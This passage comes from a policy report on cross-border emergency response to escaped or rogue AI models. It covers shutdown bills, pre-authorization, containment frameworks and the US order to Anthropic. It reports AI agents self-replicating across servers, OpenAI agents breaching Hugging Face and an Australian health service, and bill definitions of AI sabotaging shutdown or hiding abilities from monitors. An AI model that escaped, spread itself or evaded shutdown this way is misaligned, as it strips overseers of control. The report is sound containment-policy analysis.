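The guide covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors, and sorts them into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues call it China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI. It includes a phase for the aftermath of an incident, which most of the think-tank proposals lack.

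The guide is a playbook for AI service providers, though. If a model has copied itself onto rented machines, the company renting them out is not offering an AI service and may not know that the model is running there. The guide might therefore miss the company best placed to act.

Zhang and colleagues criticize China's rules for mainly targeting harmful content and conventional security problems, with little on catastrophic risks. They want regulators to require tests for dangerous abilities and to make developers commit to safety measures in advance. Those commitments belong to the first two phases. The researchers say openly that they put prevention ahead of emergency response. That priority is defensible, but it adds little to the response phase, which matters once a model is already out.

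Some Chinese efforts address loss of control specifically. In 2025, TC260 added "prevent loss of control" as a principle to its broader, non-binding safety framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release. The developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves but has not published the results.

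### Europe, the United Nations and the safety institutes

The European Union's main contribution is a set of reporting deadlines. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has two days to report an incident that causes "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure", and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the US, California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

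These rules all cover how companies report to authorities. The reports would help regulators learn from incidents, and one filed within 24 hours could start a response. But as Zhang and colleagues describe them, none of the rules commits one government to help another contain a rogue AI.

The United Nations and the international network of AI safety institutes appear to have no emergency role, but the evidence for this is indirect. Truby's call for a UN-backed framework implies that none existed when he wrote. In March 2026, Chatham House recommended that the network host rapid-response teams, which suggests that it did not already have them. Either body could have taken on a commitment since then. It is also unclear whether any of the international AI summits has produced such a commitment.

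Countries outside the US-China channel have reason to want their own arrangement. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An alert line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, because the incident was between two allies, the United States and Australia.

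| Arrangement | Level | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Talking | Lapsed |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Talking, with a shared principle as the result | Affirmed by Biden and Xi |
| US-China AI dialogue | Talking | One session in September; November session unconfirmed |
| US-China incident channel | Notifying | Agreed, with no public operating rules |
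| EU code of practice; California and New York laws | Notifying, by companies to authorities | Adopted |
| China's national plan and TC260 guide | Domestic preparation, with no commitment to other countries | Issued |
| Any cross-border duty to consult on a rogue AI | Consulting | None known |
| Any cross-border permission to contain one | Authorizing action | None known |

Shutdown bills in the United States and Britain would give domestic officials new powers, but they are still bills.

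### An escaped American model on a Chinese cloud

Suppose an American developer's model has escaped, and copies of it are running on a Chinese cloud provider's machines. The developer has confirmed that the copies are its own and wants them stopped.

Federal officials can't warn China about a rogue AI until someone tells them about it. The state laws could produce a report within one to three days, but it would go to state authorities, not to the federal officials who would use the channel. A sensible developer would call the federal government at once, but if the developer had been as slow to notice the problem as OpenAI was in July, the copies could already have been running for a week.

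The US government could then alert Beijing. Bessent has described this case, in which one country warns the other about a serious incident involving its own model. The US would at least have told Beijing that any attacks from those machines were not an American operation.

To help find the copies, the alert would need to include details such as network addresses, account names and some way to recognize the model's files. American officials may not want to share these. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

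China alone decides what happens next, because no agreement the governments have made public requires Chinese officials to acknowledge the alert, investigate it or call the cloud provider. They could do all of these under Chinese law, and presumably would if the copies were attacking Chinese hospitals. But they would also have a working copy of an advanced American model on their territory, at a time when the United States is tightening its limits on the chips China can use. Some officials would surely want to study the model before deleting it.

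If Beijing delays, Washington has poor options. It cannot give orders to a Chinese company, and breaking into the provider's machines to delete the copies would be a cyberattack on China during a crisis that the channel was supposed to calm.

The case is less clear if the Chinese provider notices the copies first. Bessent's description covers warnings about a country's own models, and this model is American. The September texts refer only to "incidents", which is broad enough to let China give a warning, but nothing made public requires it to. China might not know whose model it was, and it could also suspect that American intelligence had put it there.

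Even if Beijing replied within hours that the provider had shut the machines down, the United States would have no agreed way to check this or to find out whether anyone had kept a copy of the weights. The developer would have to decide whether to treat the emergency as over based only on Beijing's message.

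## What pre-authorization means and the argument for it

A Chinese cloud provider hosting copies of an escaped American model could probably suspend the machines within minutes, but getting permission would take longer. Pre-authorization means deciding on that permission beforehand.

Pre-authorization is permission, given before an emergency by someone with the power to grant it, for a named party to take a stated action once a stated condition holds. Suppose the United States and China agreed that if a developer confirms that its model is running on a provider's machines without the developer's consent, the provider's duty manager may suspend those machines for 48 hours without asking either government. The manager would still have to check that the confirmation was genuine, but would not have to decide whether suspension was a good idea or who had to approve it.

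### How it differs from plans, emergency powers and automatic stops

A contingency plan describes what people intend to do but doesn't authorize them to do it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry of such plans. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" responses to a set of scenarios, specifying thresholds, actions and resources. A company might have to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred. The bond would make the plans more credible, but filing a plan would not give a cloud provider any new right to cut off a customer.

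A discretionary emergency power lets an official act, but the official must decide during the crisis whether and how to use it. One example is *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed to a UK cybersecurity bill. It would allow regulations letting a minister shut down data centers or AI systems, but only if the minister had "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI-related security or operational failure posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines catastrophic risk broadly, so the minister would still have to judge whether a given event qualified, and would also have to decide what to shut down.

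By early June 2026 the House of Commons had not considered the amendment. In September the government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. This objection is reasonable for a purely national power but less reasonable for an international agreement, which would be meant to reach copies abroad.

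The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a shutdown bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, falls between a discretionary power and pre-authorization. It lists the incidents that would allow an order, such as an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. But the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" then order whatever action is "proportionate". To make the bill a pre-authorization, Congress would have to specify which actions go with which incidents.

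An automatic stop operates without a human decision at the time. For example, a data center could run software that disconnects an AI agent once it exceeds a set rate of actions. People choose the limit in advance, and the software applies it even if the alarm is false.

| Arrangement | Conditions set in advance | Permission in advance | Human decision at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contingency plan | Usually | No | Yes |
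| Discretionary emergency power | Only broadly | Yes | Yes, on whether to act and how |
| Automatic stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pre-authorization | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly on whether the conditions hold |

### The argument from speed

The case for pre-authorization rests on four premises:

1. Containing a rogue AI gets harder as time passes.
2. Getting consent across borders during the crisis would take longer than responders have.
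3. People can specify the necessary decisions well enough beforehand.
4. Mistakes made under a prior rule cost less than delay.

If a rogue AI can copy itself, responders have to find and disable every copy, so time matters. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested how fast this could happen. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model has published weights and runs on one data-center chip. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a working copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Across the paper's experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

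These were easy targets, though. Each server had a single planted weakness, no defenses, and login details that the model could find once inside. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack. Even so, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in only a third of its attempts on the first test target, excluding runs in which it refused. Few servers on the open internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck. A real rogue AI might therefore spread slowly or not at all. Waiting can also help, as it did in July, when OpenAI could shut its agents down once it had recognized them as its own.

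Success rates are rising fast, however. When the researchers asked Anthropic's models to hack a server and install Qwen on it, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Delay can also do harm when a system doesn't multiply. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines that responders can identify. The window closes once the system has built up backups elsewhere. So the premise seems sound for systems that spread or entrench themselves, but much weaker for one that does neither.

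The evidence on cross-border consent comes mostly from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the game, they learned that rogue AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide. All four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China, but thought it would be hard to set up in time, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing to be already in place.

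The exercise simulated only the US side, so this is evidence of what American players expected, not of how long Chinese consent would take. Governments might move much faster in a real emergency. Some responses need no government consent, as OpenAI and Hugging Face showed. Some international organizations also already have their own protocols. Chatham House cites the Financial Stability Board's arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis.

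But the Financial Stability Board doesn't run data centers, and company-to-company cooperation works only if both companies are willing and legally free to act. The premise is probably right for the United States and China, given the unanswered calls about the 2023 balloon, but it is less certain for close allies.

Specifying decisions beforehand is easiest inside one organization. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes rules for doing so. If an AI system causes losses by acting too fast for its overseers to notice or intervene, one rule requires them to halt it, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm, and change the design before the system runs again. Another bars a restart until safeguards have proved adequate for the abilities the model has shown. These rules cover the end of an incident as well as the start, which few of the international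 proposals do.

Such rules are much harder to write for many organizations and an unknown attacker. Mengesha notes that AI harms often lack the clear categories of nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. A model might copy itself out of a company and then get no further, leaving it unclear whether there is an emergency. The RAND players also wanted incompatible responses depending on who was responsible, so a rule that assumed the wrong culprit could make things far worse. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to deter China around Taiwan, whereas a rogue AI would have required rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

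The same players did find some "no-regret" actions that they would take whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. A government could authorize isolation in advance without knowing who the attacker would be. But this supports pre-authorizing only part of the response, because retaliation, military moves and most diplomacy would still need a decision at the time.

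The claim that mistakes do less harm than delay is the weakest of the four if it is meant to cover every measure. Delay gives people a chance to catch an error, and a duty manager following a rule at night could suspend machines that a hospital needs. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to loosen it, although missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

Much depends on how easily responders can undo the action and how often alarms are false. Suspending a few rented machines for 48 hours will usually do limited damage, and the provider can switch them back on, but cutting power to a region could kill people before anyone discovers the mistake. The premise is therefore plausible for small, reversible measures, which is where pre-authorization makes the most sense.

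### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rogue AI's copies double every 6 hours and that responders can stop all of them as soon as they have approval. After *t* hours, there are 2^(*t*/6) times as many copies as at the start.

If the number of copies doubles every six hours, a 36-hour approval allows six doublings, which multiplies the number by 64 before containment begins. A 3-hour approval allows half a doubling, which multiplies it by about 1.4. Starting from 10 copies, responders would face 640 in the slow case and about 14 in the fast one. A small team could perhaps track down 14 copies in a day, but probably not 640 in several countries.

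The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| How the copies spread | Copies after 3 hours, from one | Copies after 36 hours, from one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They don't | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling every 6 hours | 1.4 | 64 |
| Doubling every 53 minutes | About 11 | Over 2 trillion in theory |
| Doubling every 10 minutes | 262,144 | No meaningful number |

If the copies don't spread, the faster approval prevents only the harm that one copy does in 33 hours. That harm could still be serious if the copy is attacking a hospital, but otherwise it may be better to spend the time checking the facts.

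The 53-minute figure comes from a simulator that Palisade Research built using measurements from its replication experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in the simulator, which implies a doubling about every 53 minutes if growth was steady. This is an extreme case because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. The copies would run out of such machines long before they reached 2 trillion.

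If the AI's copies double every 10 minutes, even a 3-hour approval is too slow. Only an automatic stop, or defenses that prevent the spread, would work. Pre-authorization therefore helps most in a middle range, where the copies spread over hours.

Pre-authorization also helps only if someone notices the problem early. OpenAI took at least a week to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. A system doubling every 6 hours would double 28 times in a week, turning one copy into about 270 million. In practice, it would probably have filled every machine it could reach by then, so saving 33 hours on approval would hardly matter.

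### Gruetzemacher's framework

If the case for acting early depends on the size of the measure, a playbook needs a way to sort measures by size. Gruetzemacher published the most detailed attempt at this in May 2026. It includes no response plan for incidents where control cannot be regained, because the only remedy is to make them less likely beforehand. For example, power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass.

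For recoverable incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment for accidental and adversarial losses of control. An accident should stop once something breaks the connection between the systems involved, so he recommends circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor when a reading leaves the safe range. If someone or something tampers with a breaker, the breaker should disconnect the system by default.

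An adversarial system adapts to what responders do, so a stop that resets quickly could give it another chance. For such systems, Gruetzemacher recommends escalatory measures, in which a person orders each step, more severe steps need approval from higher up, and each step stays in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. He borrows the idea of a ladder from nuclear strategy but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate. He thinks that companies and governments could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas escalatory measures would need the kind of authorization that states reserve for national security.

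Both kinds of measure come in three classes of severity:

| Class | When it applies | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalatory measures for adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The incident does not justify significant limits on critical infrastructure; measures affect one data center at most | Automatic kill switches, required human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
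| 1 | The incident justifies significant limits on critical infrastructure | Dividing up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying access to computing, an international response |
| 2 | The incident justifies a widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production |

To match incidents to measures, Gruetzemacher further sorts them by how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure. For adversarial incidents, he also considers how capable the system is. A weak system with few footholds is a "nuisance rogue", while a swarm of modest agents can be hard to remove because they are so widespread. The worst case is a capable system that is already entrenched. For accidents, he considers speed instead, from a sudden cascade, similar to a flash crash in a financial market, to a "slow capture" in which people gradually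 lose control as their dependence on AI grows over years. A circuit breaker seems unlikely to help with slow capture, since there may be no particular moment when anything passes a limit.

He suggests that the threshold for each class should roughly equal the damage that its measures would cause. A government would cut a national network only if the incident were about as harmful as losing the network. This rule is sensible, but it would have to count the damage still to come, because containment is easiest soon after a capable system escapes, when it may have done almost no harm.

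Gruetzemacher thinks automatic stops are generally unsuited to Class 2. Shutting down power and production could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so a single false alarm could itself be catastrophic. Before a shutdown, he would require extremely high confidence that the threat is real and approval at the highest political level. His one exception is that automatic stops with extreme thresholds might be useful if the loss of control has already damaged people's ability to carry out containment. He also suggests that a protocol may be needed for shutting down by default if responders can't reach the people who control the infrastructure.

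Pre-authorization best suits the more limited Class 1 measures, such as suspending part of a cloud provider's service, which are large enough to need permission but can often be reversed. Operators can usually take Class 0 measures on their own systems without anyone's permission, and Class 2 measures are too dangerous to approve years ahead based on a written condition. Gruetzemacher includes "pre-negotiated protocols" for disconnecting infrastructure across borders, although he lists them under circuit breakers.

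He acknowledges that the framework leaves out detection and verification, but argues that a response should still work if both are poor. This is hard to reconcile with the near-certainty he requires for Class 2. The omission also affects milder measures, because responders must know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial before choosing between a quick reset and a lasting restriction. In July, Hugging Face's staff could not even rule out an ordinary crime.

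Gruetzemacher also sets geopolitics aside, which matters more for an international playbook than for a national one. His classes measure how much infrastructure a response would disrupt, without accounting for borders. If an escaped American model were running in one Chinese data center, isolating it could count as Class 0, the mildest class, but would still need the consent of a Chinese company or the Chinese government.

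## Who may give the order

International agreements rarely bind companies directly, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself let anyone give orders at a data center in China, which is governed by Chinese law. The European Union is a partial exception, because companies must obey its regulations even without a national law. Under a playbook, governments would therefore agree on a plan, and each would make sure that its own law lets a named official give the orders the plan calls for. When the trigger occurs, that official would order a company in the country to act, and the company's engineers would carry out the order.

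The response fails wherever no official is both authorized and willing to give the order. A country might sign the plan but never pass the law needed to carry it out. Its official might have authority over AI developers but not over the cloud provider whose machines are running copies of the AI. Or the official might have full authority and decide not to use it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the kill switches that lawmakers want, and on what.

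### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal on who may give the order is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the last weeks of the session. If that fails, he would have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control the House and he will become their fourth-ranking member there.

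The bill gives the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cyber defense agency. Under the draft dated July 13 on the U.S. House of Representatives website, a company must obey if it meets two tests. First, the computing used to develop its AI system must have been worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Second, the company must offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. The Secretary would update both tests every year. A company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

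These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder options when writing the rules, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary may give an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count:

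1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

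The bill's definition of loss of control is very broad. Read literally, it would cover a shopping agent that starts seeking loyalty points instead of low prices, provided the model behind it is big enough. The bill also does not specify how sure the Secretary must be before ordering a shutdown. But the Secretary could order one only after an incident has occurred, not in response to a warning.

None of these events counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach of Hugging Face began during a test that used an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the exemption stopped applying once the agents reached another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that the Act did not cover the research prototype because the company was not offering it to anybody. The draft may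 fit the breach poorly because it predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days.

Before giving an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any action the Secretary orders would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department would then verify this by audit or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

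A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the petition is denied. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Defying an order for a week would therefore cost at most $140 million, a serious sum for a company near the $500 million revenue threshold but probably not for the largest developers. The Attorney General could also sue.

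The bill's main weakness as a containment law is that it covers only companies that offer large models, not carriers or cloud providers that merely rent out machines. A cloud company that sells access to a large model through its own service might be covered if it earns enough from doing so, but someone running a stolen copy would not be. Although the bill treats a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, the order would go to the developer, who may have no way to stop a copy on another company's machines. Such an order would have worked on OpenAI in July, because OpenAI held the weights, but it would do very little about copies on a Chinese cloud.

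The bill's reporting rule is also slow, since a company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on July 20, so even if the Act had applied, it could have waited until August 4 to report it. The Secretary might hear sooner from a victim or an intelligence agency, but a plan meant to work within hours can't depend on that.

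### The British amendments

A British proposal covers the companies that the American bill leaves out. Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have allowed ministers to give themselves, through regulations, the power to order a data center to shut down, whoever owns the models inside it. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. Its supporters included Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs.

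The wording that the UK Parliament published might not cover an escaped copy of an AI system running secretly on rented machines. An emergency must involve an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre", which the clause defines as one made available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The escaped copy would not be available to anybody.

In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised clause that would largely close this gap. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), it covers an emergency caused by any AI system "operating from data centres". It also puts duties on companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, with up to two years in prison for failing to meet them.

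Both versions require data center operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, give the minister a secure channel, and practice receiving orders in regular exercises. Before restarting, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Operators could go to the High Court, which could order compensation, but as drafted that right is attached to the minister's enforcement powers and may not cover the shutdown order itself.

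Clement-Jones called the power a "democratically accountable" last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected it on September 11, mainly because a British block would not reach models abroad. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks a switch held by one country would mostly fail without the cooperation of AI providers and infrastructure companies (Monitor, 2026, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*).

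A British shutdown order could not stop a model that serves British users from American servers. But an escaped model might also be running in Britain, and then only British authorities could order the data center to stop it. If every country refused to create this power because it does not apply in other countries, no country hosting a copy would have a legal way to shut that copy down.

The government's own amendments to the bill would also give it powers that overlap with the ones it refused. A minister could direct providers of essential goods and services to disable, modify or stop using another company's product if the product creates a risk to national security. The minister must consider the direction necessary and proportionate. The supplier can be anywhere in the world, and the direction can require action outside the UK. Another amendment would let a second cabinet minister, the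 Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, use the same powers, which could matter if the first is unreachable during an emergency.

With these powers, a minister could disconnect a power company or a hospital from a dangerous AI service, but the service itself would keep running. In October, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported a further government clause that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A government that expects foreign companies to accept its inspectors can't easily argue that its powers end at the border, although a shutdown, unlike an inspection, can't be delayed until a reluctant company cooperates.

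### Washington's order to Anthropic

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw two advanced models, using a law written for other purposes. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for all users.

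Neither model had escaped. The government was concerned that users could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. But the case is the best available evidence of how a national order with worldwide effects works in practice.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the likely legal basis. US export controls cover technology as well as goods, and the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public rulemaking. It had done this before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the authority plausible but doubts that it covers everything in the order. When people use a model remotely, its weights never leave the developer's servers, so it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to cover remote access to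 controlled technology, which suggests that its members also doubted that existing law covered it.

Anthropic chose to cooperate, so no court ruled on whether the law allows such an order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the government let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Officials learned that a letter can take a model offline worldwide for 18 days. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the unprecedented order worried developers and their customers.

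Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace this improvisation with proper standards and a defined process. In December, Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" described the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The power to block a model is most useful before release and would not necessarily reach an escaped copy.

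These bills would also put a different department in charge. If Congress passed one of them along with the AI Kill Switch Act, Commerce and Homeland Security could each order the same developer to stop, and a foreign government with an urgent warning would need to know which one to call. States might also have a role. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, while an outline its Democratic sponsor published in November would keep more protective state laws.

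### Four possible deciders

An international plan could give the decision to one state (probably the developer's home country), to the states where copies of the AI are running, or to an international body. It could also let operators act on their own. Each would be better placed in some emergencies than in others.

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state | Hours, once officials agree | Mostly second-hand, from developers and their partners | To its own courts and voters |
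| The states hosting the system | Hours in one country; in several, as slow as the slowest | Can find the machines and the customer, but perhaps not the model's owner | To the people who would bear the local costs |
| An international body | Slow, unless members have given permission in advance | Depends on what members and developers share | To member governments, with little recourse for companies or users |
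| Operators alone | Minutes | Best, but only about their own systems | Through contracts and regulators, mostly afterwards |

With the June order, Washington alone got a worldwide result because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and complied. If copies had been running elsewhere, the order would not have stopped them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested building AI chips that work only with a valid license, which Axios describes as the ultimate kill switch. Whoever issued the licenses could then stop a model on such chips in any country. China seems unlikely to install many chips that Washington could turn off, and the United States seems just as unlikely to install chips that Beijing could, so this would probably work best among allies.

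Host states have the clearest legal right to act, since they have the machines on their territory and can send police if a company refuses. But they may know very little about the model. British officials who found an unfamiliar system in a data center outside London might need the developer to tell them what it was, and the developer might not yet have noticed that it was missing. If copies were running in several countries, one slow government could undo the work of the others by leaving a copy free to spread again.

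An international body would have the broadest mandate and could prevent governments from giving contradictory orders. Truby's single UN-backed channel is one example. But if the United States and China both joined, the body would probably need both to agree before it acted against a system in either country, so each could protect a system on its own territory. It also could not carry out a shutdown itself. It seems better suited to confirming facts than to giving orders. For example, it could certify within a few hours that a developer's report is genuine, and host states that had agreed beforehand would then act on the certificate.

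Operators can act fastest, and their tools are improving. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In July, Hugging Face's staff expelled the intruders from their servers without waiting for a government. But in June, OpenAI's on-call staff, who had more information than any official, let the test continue.

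OpenAI's decision points to a problem with relying on operators alone. A developer loses money and reputation when it stops its own model, so it has a reason to read an ambiguous alert as harmless. It may also disagree with the government in good faith. Before the June order, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused because it thought the problem was minor. Anthropic may have been right, but a playbook also needs to cover cases where the developer is wrong.

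The most workable arrangement is probably to give each party authority over what it can already control. Operators would act at once on their own machines. If they didn't, or couldn't, the developer's home state could order the developer to stop the model and help identify copies, and each host state could give orders to the companies on its territory. An international body would pass on warnings and check claims. This would be slower than a single global command, but every order would come from someone with legal authority over the company that must carry it out. It would still fail if a host state refused to act, a problem that changing who gives the order would not solve.

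### Acting before anyone has checked

Under any of these arrangements, an official would sometimes have to act on a claim that no independent party has verified. The government and Anthropic still disagreed about basic facts when the June order arrived. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. In his account, this gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No neutral body existed to settle the disagreement before the models went offline.

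A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment finds too dangerous. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Requiring an outside assessment works well for blocking a release, which can usually wait a few weeks, but poorly for stopping copies that are already spreading, because they could be out of reach by the time the assessors finished.

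Prior consent can avoid this problem. If a cloud provider has signed a contract allowing a 48-hour suspension on a developer's confirmed report, and the customer has accepted those terms, neither can fairly complain that they weren't consulted. They knew the rule might sometimes be applied by mistake and agreed anyway, presumably because they wanted the same protection from other people's rogue systems. The same is true of a government that ratifies a playbook.

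The argument works only if people can tell what they are agreeing to. A 48-hour suspension after a verified message from the developer is specific enough. Consent to "proportionate" action whenever a system pursues an unintended goal gives almost unlimited authority, because so many events would qualify. The consent also may not be very free, since a small company that needs computing power will accept whatever terms the big cloud providers offer. Regulators would have to make sure those terms were reasonable.

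Consent also covers only those who gave it. A hospital may depend on software that runs on the suspended machines, which the software's supplier rents from a provider the hospital doesn't know exists. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify such users if practicable, but only the developer could petition the Secretary or go to court under the bill. A hospital that thought the order was a mistake would have to persuade the developer to object.

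People in other countries have even less say. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) describes users in London, Tokyo and Berlin all losing access at once because of a letter from an American official. Two days after the order, Kohli (2026) wrote in an opinion article for an Indian broadcaster, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that a model businesses had built their work on had disappeared overnight. In the British House of Commons, the chair of the science and technology committee cited the order as a reason to worry about dependence on foreign technology (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Washington think tank CEPA found that the order, meant to prevent cyberattacks, had also hurt the people defending against them.

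In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether it was a legitimate security measure or an overreaction. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But a German company that loses a service it depends on has the same problem whatever the motive, and it has no say in American elections.

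Withdrawing a service, however, is different from switching off machines in another country. The June order required an American company to stop providing a service from its own servers. Foreign users had reason to be angry, but the United States had not acted on anyone else's territory. Containing an escaped model could require a country to do so. An agreement between the United States and Britain could authorize each to shut down copies at home, and perhaps to do so at the other's request, but it could not authorize either to shut down machines in Brazil if Brazil had not joined.

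Defenders of early action can fairly answer that Brazilians did not consent to the rogue AI either. If the copies in Britain were attacking Brazilian hospitals, waiting for complete proof would also put Brazilians at serious risk without their consent. This is a strong argument for letting Britain act quickly against the copies on its own territory, even if some Brazilian customers lose a service. It does not justify breaking into Brazilian machines, at least while Brazil's authorities can be reached and are willing to help.

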